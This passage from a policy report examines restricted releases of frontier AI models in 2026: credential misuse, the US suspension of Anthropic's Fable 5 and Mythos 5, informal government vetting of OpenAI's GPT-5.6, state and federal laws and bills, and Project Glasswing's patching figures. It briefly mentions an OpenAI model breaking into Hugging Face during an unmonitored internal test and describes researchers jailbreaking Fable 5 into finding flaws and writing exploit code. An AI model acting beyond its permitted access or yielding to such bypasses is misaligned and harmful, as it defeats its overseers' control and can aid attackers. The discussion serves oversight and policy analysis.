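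Someone other than the approved user may be using the account. Anthropic has confirmed that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from enterprise customers. It didn't say whether any of these credentials gave access to a restricted model. It responded by keeping data long enough to spot abnormal behaviour and building the search for stolen credentials into the new monitoring system.

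Hardware keys should prevent many thefts of this kind, but they don't stop a member from signing in and handing the laptop to somebody else. Many organisational controls also depend on trust. Red Team applicants to Anthropic attest that they carry out background checks and control their staff's devices. Anthropic can count seats and reject an old API key automatically, but it can't tell from a login whether a company checked a new employee's background.

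Resale is difficult to assess. The companies' bans show that they consider it a risk, but don't show whether it has happened. A buyer using a member's account might look much like a busy new colleague, at least until the pattern of requests changed.

OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for individual Blue members, removed access from the affected accounts and apologised. It asked those members to verify themselves again and reapply under the current rules. In its notice, OpenAI didn't explain the fault, say how many people it affected or promise that they would get their access back.

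## The US government's part in release decisions

Developers write the rules for their own access programmes, but in 2026 US officials also began to influence who receives the most capable American models. They have done so in three ways, all of which they used in June 2026. Government experts test models that developers submit voluntarily. The Commerce Department imposes export controls, which companies must obey. Officials also ask companies to limit releases. Companies can legally refuse these requests, but they may not want to, because the officials could impose export controls on them.

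### Voluntary testing and the June order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with several leading developers. By June, Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms helped it look for ways around the model's safeguards. Agreements like these let officials examine a model before its release but don't let them stop the release.

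President Trump added to this system on 2 June 2026 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The White House had planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but postponed it over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the original version proposed a 90-day government review, which the final version cut to 30 days.

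Trump gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark, or standard test, of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber work. The agencies also had to set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model reaches the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". The threshold is also classified, so a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

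The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can then jointly choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though people often take them to be a delay before public release. A participating developer could therefore give the model to government testers for a month and then to selected partners for a further period before releasing it to the public. The order does not limit how long selected partners can have the model before the public does.

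Trump's order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, reads this as leaving developers in control of when to release a model, with no government veto. Companies that decline to take part face no penalty, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that they may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources. The law journal Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system through this order, because he would have needed a new law or an existing statute that the order does not invoke.

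The clause on licensing limits only what officials can do under one section of the order. A later provision preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and another prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court. The Commerce Department could therefore still use its export powers, and it did so ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

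Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology abroad. They can also apply inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreign national may count as a "deemed export" and require a licence.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Because the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

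According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models and is one of its major investors. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

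Anthropic said that the bypass was minor and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It tested this claim over the next two weeks and reported that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

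The administration objected partly to Anthropic's conduct. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* that, according to the administration, Amazon had raised concerns about a jailbreak and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. If so, officials may have worried about how Anthropic would handle the next report as well as this one. They did not publish a technical case that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

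Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the Amazon examples gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because a prompt that gets past the safeguards for an easy flaw might also work for a hard one that weaker models would miss. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and that researchers from the Center tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Their agreement is awkward for the Commerce Department, which runs the Center and imposed the controls. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique.

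Anthropic's description of the bypass also changed. On 12 June, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Its 30 June account included the exploit demonstration, which makes the bypass sound less like ordinary maintenance. Even so, cutting off every foreign user seems disproportionate to the public evidence, unless the government knew something it did not disclose.

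Anthropic also objected more broadly that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so recalling a model over a narrow one would essentially halt new releases if officials did the same to every company. The company did not object to the government having the power to block an unsafe model. It wanted Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts, and said this directive did not meet that standard.

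### Access returns in stages

In a letter to Anthropic on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted part of the restriction. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that roughly 100 companies and federal agencies were cleared. The controls still applied to every other organisation, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

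The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted the approved users more than they trusted Fable's classifiers. Lutnick wrote that the department had assessed "diversion risks", the danger of controlled technology reaching the wrong people, and that appropriate safeguards were now in place. He reserved the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and the list of approved organisations at any time.

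The government removed the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly, and Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to its other American and foreign partners. So the government still had some say in who received Mythos 5 after the legal restriction ended.

Anthropic announced four commitments the same day. Under the first, designated government partners will get earlier access to new models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the testers. The company will also tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.

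The other two commitments are to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to help create a voluntary, industry-wide standard for security and testing. The testing commitment goes beyond the June order in one useful way. The classified benchmark measures a model's capabilities, whereas the Amazon dispute was about whether Fable's safeguards could keep people from using those capabilities.

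Anthropic had not yet said how long these tests would last or what would happen if officials disliked the results. The commitments are voluntary, but Anthropic has reason to take them seriously. In his letter, Lutnick cited the company's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases," and he kept the option of tightening the controls again.

### Informal requests

Officials may have tried to limit access to Mythos before they imposed any export controls. Payment Expert reported in May that the government had intervened over Project Glasswing. This was several weeks before the June directive, so any pressure was probably informal. Any delay to expansion was short, because Anthropic added partners from other countries on 2 June.

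The evidence of a government request is much stronger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to release the model first to a small set of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

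The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick also took part, calling OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after the company had shared its plans with senior officials. According to Axios, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI was already working with the administration before the Anthropic suspension, but the suspension may have made the company more willing to agree.

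OpenAI's own safety rules did not require the restriction. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had not crossed the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce one that worked.

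The preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations. Amazon's Bedrock service was one route to the model, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI did not name the organisations, so outsiders could not tell whom officials had approved or whether they had turned anyone away. Altman told staff in a memo obtained by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". OpenAI described a slightly looser process to Roytburg and Nolan, in which it shared names and the government gave feedback. The company expected to add more customers the following week.

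In a public post, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. OpenAI said that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. It had agreed to the process because it thought cooperation was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks.

The Center tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company also planned two more weeks of human testing, so it may have been able to use the time. Axios' *Scoop* reported in July that a source had confirmed a government "green light" for the full launch. The model launched on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

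A White House official disputed that description, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decided the timing and scope of releases, cited the licensing clause in the June order, and said that all testing and meetings were voluntary.

This is legally correct, because OpenAI had received no export directive and the order gave officials no power to approve its customers. But Altman told his employees that the government was approving customers, and OpenAI acted accordingly. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent before the launch and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. Officials seem to have influenced more than the launch date, although the company may have welcomed some of the changes.

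Critics called the result an informal licensing system. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that it had "no consistent rules", as Roytburg and Nolan reported. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank regularly opposes the administration, but it accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may even have been legitimate. It mainly objects that officials can do this in secret, without legal safeguards. A company that gives in to a phone call may have no written directive to challenge, as it would with an export control.

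### The August framework

OpenAI hoped that the framework Trump had ordered in June would replace these improvised arrangements. On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline, but would not say what was in it or who had seen it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies, including Microsoft, according to Forlini (2026).

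People briefed on those meetings described parts of the framework to Axios. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the government review of up to 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Several agencies would take part in the review, rather than a single office. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because later training could change both a model's abilities and its safeguards.

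The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after their release. It therefore does not cover the releases that are hardest to reverse. Including open models might not have achieved much under a voluntary scheme, since Chinese companies that publish them would be unlikely to submit them to the US government, but American developers of open models could have taken part.

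It was also unclear which trusted partners would get early access and whether they could include foreign governments. The second question matters greatly to allies whose companies lost access to Mythos 5 in June. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the European Union declined to comment on the framework and that Britain did not respond to its questions.

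The order explains only part of this secrecy, since it classified the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that the White House was not going to "broadcast them to everyone", even with unclassified materials. Hiding the benchmark is defensible because its questions could reveal which attacks worry the government most. That argument hardly applies to rules on how long a review lasts, who conducts it or how a company can object to the result.

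The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. It wants the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the scheme (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Later that month, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing among other things that secrecy favours the largest developers (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026).

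The lawsuit soon produced 132 pages of government records, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from the first page except that the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy continued its case. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. There has been no public sign of its release since.

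### GPT-6 and the 5.2 models

The framework is secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell how officials have applied it. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) claims that new frontier models were already going through the review in September. The group was suing for the documents that could confirm this, so its claim does not establish which models officials reviewed or what they decided.

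OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was an obvious candidate for government involvement in its release. It was a closed model that OpenAI itself had rated Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI had promised in August that government agencies would test it. The release on 3 September also began with a limited set of organisations. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, described the first users as businesses. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access for paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days.

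The limited start resembled the GPT-5.6 preview but was planned to last days, not weeks. It is not publicly known whether the government asked for it or approved the first organisations. On 7 August, 27 days before the launch, OpenAI first said that Astra might be Critical. That would have left time for most of a 30-day review, but OpenAI was also running its own tests and strengthening its safeguards during that time.

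Anthropic released its 5.2 models on 9 November. The clearest sign of government involvement is the joint review of new applicants for the least restricted tier of access to Mythos 5.2, which closely matches the joint selection of trusted partners in the June order. Anthropic's June commitments would also give officials early access to the new models if those models advanced abilities relevant to national security. But neither the company nor the government has publicly established that the 5.2 models went through the August framework, how long any review lasted or whether it changed the release. Fable 5.2 became generally available without first having a public preview for government-approved customers like the one for GPT-5.6.

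## Legal duties before release

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on highly capable AI models, but none of these laws requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing one. Some of the rules require developers to publish or file a report about the model, and others require them to assess and reduce its risks. One bill now before the US Congress would require a regulator's approval before release. For now, developers can mostly choose their own customers.

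### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes the heaviest duties. It applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and sets extra duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it should be exempt.

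A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model months before its launch. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model (including by trying to break its safeguards), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

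The Act doesn't specify how much testing or mitigation is enough. For that, most leading developers rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that gives them one way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

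Signatories must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept and may not go ahead with a release that exceeds it. They must also send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report with their test results, safeguards and reasons for considering the release acceptable. The report is due by the time the model reaches the EU market. The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report first. Officials therefore have no guaranteed time to study the report before customers start using the model.

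The Code comes closest of these rules to addressing who receives a model. Its examples of safeguards include limiting API access to vetted users, widening access gradually as the developer monitors use, and not publishing the weights at first. Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programmes fit these examples well. But a signatory may choose other safeguards, and the Code does not specify how to vet users.

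Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission could make a developer narrow access to a model already on sale, but not widen it, because the EU AI Act gives nobody a right to be supplied. European banks and agencies that were asking for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 therefore had no remedy under the Act.

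### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Before or when deploying a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a transparency report that includes its intended uses and any general restrictions or conditions on its use. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe outside evaluators' role in them. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a weapons attack or a model escaping control.

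A restricted release probably triggers the duty to publish under SB 53. Under that law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Project Glasswing's partners received Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws, which appears to count as use. A developer that gave a model only to outside testers could probably wait to publish.

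Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the framework. Documents like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework were voluntary before SB 53 gave them some legal force. Developers still write their own frameworks and can change them, as long as they publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking this law.

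The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, with similar thresholds, frameworks and transparency reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

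Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The think tank considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a transparency report published on launch day comes too late for people outside the company to influence the launch.

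| Law | Publish or file a report | Assess and reduce risk | Obtain approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, mainly to regulators | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes, to the public | Only as the developer's own framework provides | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, to the public | Only as the developer's own framework provides | No |

Computing thresholds can also miss small, specialised models. Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each unit of training data), its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fifth of the EU threshold and a fiftieth of California's. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares,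 2026) describes how other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses, after which it had a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. The paper also cites a survey of advanced biological AI tools in which 61.5 per cent of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Developers of such tools may have no duty under these laws even to publish a report.

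### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a law of this kind. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that they wanted more uniform rules across the country. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft differed from the state laws in several ways, such as not counting a model's deception of its developer as a safety incident. By July the bill had become the FRONTIER Act, and its sponsors had added deception to the list of safety incidents.

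The July version would also have required a transparency report when a developer deployed a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a new report after a "substantial modification", which can include a significant change in how people access the model, such as the release of its weights. Moving from a few approved partners to general availability might also count if the change called for a new risk assessment.

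The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. The assessor would judge whether the company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. A restricted release could help a company meet this test by removing some of the risk while keeping much of the benefit. The assessor could not veto a launch, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary.

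The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or use inside the company. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too immediate. The order would expire after 45 days.
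2. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a fresh finding.
3. The company could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington.

Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, a clear improvement on the unexplained directive behind the June suspension of Anthropic's models. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million per violation per day. The power to "restrict" deployment seems broad enough for the secretary to limit a model to certain users, though only in an emergency.

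No other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the June suspension, because the bypass that led to it, as Anthropic described it, posed a risk far below 50 deaths, and the government could still have used export controls for a lesser security concern.

Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though she says they are still talking. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, but the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call the bill the least prescriptive of the three main ones because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

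### Approval and government testing

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing advanced models. Independent organisations would assess the models, as under the FRONTIER Act, but FRONTIER would let a company release a model unless the secretary intervened. Under MONITOR, a shortage of regulatory staff could therefore delay a safe model, though regulators would not have to prove an emergency before stopping a dangerous one.

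Hashim and colleagues consider the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before staff or customers could use them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

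This plan covers more of the process than the other bills. OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so a rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered it. A rule requiring tests before staff use might not have covered it either, since the failure happened during testing, but evaluators already inside the company might have noticed that nobody was monitoring the model.

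Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy sponsor the draft, the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Maloy said developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. The secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, more than twice the seven months Anthropic took to go from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2.

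### Anthropic's bill

On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company had been circulating among lawmakers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite that part.

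Anthropic's bill is weaker than California's law and the FRONTIER Act mainly because it requires going to court first. Its threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* highlighted, is much the same as theirs. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, and that Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety.

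The criticism is largely fair. The Commerce Department did not need a judge's approval to impose the June suspension. Anthropic had good reason to want a process based on evidence, and a court would provide one. But the July version of the FRONTIER Act also gave companies a hearing and access to the courts, though it let the secretary act first if the danger was immediate.

| Proposal | Who could block a release | Grounds | Process |
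|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Temporary order, then a hearing and court review |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator | No approval | Independent assessment and approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger | Government tests against federal standards |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government proves its case first |

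Support for overriding state laws seems to have weakened during the autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described another draft, under negotiation in the Senate in September, that would have let the federal government block unsafe models, imposed a legal duty of care on developers, and overridden state AI laws. By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. The White House was also adding demands without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues reported that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

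These proposals all focus on whether a model is safe enough to release. A regulator could use some of them to limit who gets a model, but their main provisions don't set criteria for choosing customers, require developers to explain refusals, or let rejected applicants appeal.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. A Chinese company could therefore let foreign customers use a restricted model on its servers in China, but installing the model in a data centre abroad would fall under the controls. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers.

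The June directive to Anthropic went further than China's draft, which is mainly about keeping the model itself in the country. The directive also covered foreigners' use of models on machines Anthropic controlled. Until China's final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

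## What restricted access has achieved

Current laws leave developers largely free to choose who gets a dangerous model first. Anthropic justified its choice of partners by saying defenders needed a head start. That head start is useful only if defenders can repair their software before attackers get a comparable model.

### The head-start argument

In May 2025, eleven months before Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design*. Developers would control who can use AI's cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. They would promote lower-risk abilities widely, distribute medium-risk ones under controls, and give the riskiest only to selected defenders.

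Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) recall in *Beyond Glasswing* that they suggested small coalitions in a 2025 report, between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which later joined Glasswing. They argue that AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. Early access gives defenders time to fix the backlog before attackers can search for the same flaws. Other researchers call this period an adaptation buffer.

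Let L be the number of days between the first defenders' access and the day attackers have comparable ability. Let P be the number of days a defender needs to find, fix and install a repair. A defender admitted on day d finishes on day d + P and is exposed for:

days exposed = d + P − L (or zero, if the result is negative)

Suppose attackers catch up on day 180 (L = 180) and a partner needs 90 days to make repairs (P = 90). A partner admitted on day 0 finishes on day 90, but any partner admitted after day 90 finishes after attackers have caught up. For example, a partner admitted on day 150 finishes on day 240 and is exposed for 60 days. The developer could prevent that exposure by admitting the partner 60 days earlier or by helping it make repairs 60 days faster.

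The same values of L and P can be applied to Anthropic's actual dates, with the announcement on 7 April 2026 as day 0. The organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June (day 56) would finish with 34 days to spare. Organisations that had to wait until applications opened on 6 October (day 182) would be exposed for at least 92 days.

This formula is a simplification. Attackers do not all catch up on the same day, an exposed organisation may never be attacked, and one that was not invited still benefits when its suppliers fix their products. But the formula shows which two quantities to look for in the evidence.

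### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had each found hundreds. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

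Mozilla's figure is especially useful because it counts repairs. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders cannot work this out either, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software without adding to Anthropic's public count. Anthropic did report some indirect signs of progress. It said that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

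More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. A post on Openwall (2026), a site for security professionals, recorded early totals from Anthropic's public dashboard, and the company has since published newer totals there (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
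| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November totals include flaws found by other Claude models, so they overstate what the restricted ones achieved.

Most of the possible flaws are still unverified. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or 17 per cent, and confirmed 6,009 as real. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and had confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical. By then, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

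VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower total of 217 fixes. Cornelißen attributes the difference to a status label in Anthropic's disclosure ledger. The figure of 629 is probably the better measure of repairs because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic. Neither figure measures how many users have installed the patches.

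VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and found that attackers had exploited only two. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But it could also mean that maintainers used their head start to fix most of the flaws before attackers found them.

### Why repair became the bottleneck

Mythos Preview can find possible flaws far faster than people can deal with them. Someone has to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a patch that doesn't break anything else, and the software's users have to test and install it. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024 as a reason not to rush.

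Maintainers were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports when Anthropic's reports arrived, and some asked the company to slow down. Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but this presumably excludes bugs that were still unpatched.

The dashboard suggests that repairs usually take much longer. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. By 2 November, 164 days later, maintainers had patched 629 flaws, including some reported since May. Even if all 629 had been among the first 1,596, only 39 per cent of those would have been patched. Some of the early reports were probably false alarms or duplicates, and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce. Still, a P of 90 days looks optimistic for software that volunteers maintain.

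Reports also piled up before they reached maintainers. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had gone out after the firms' review. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly, without that review. Delay wastes some of the work because other people may find the same flaw first. In September, VulnCheck counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

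Since October, Anthropic has sent unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). This gets reports out sooner but leaves maintainers to check them. VulnCheck reported that the curl project had judged 19 of 34 published reports not to be vulnerabilities and six to be of low severity, with nine still awaiting assessment. Many of the 19 may be real bugs that aren't security problems, but a volunteer has to read each report to find out.

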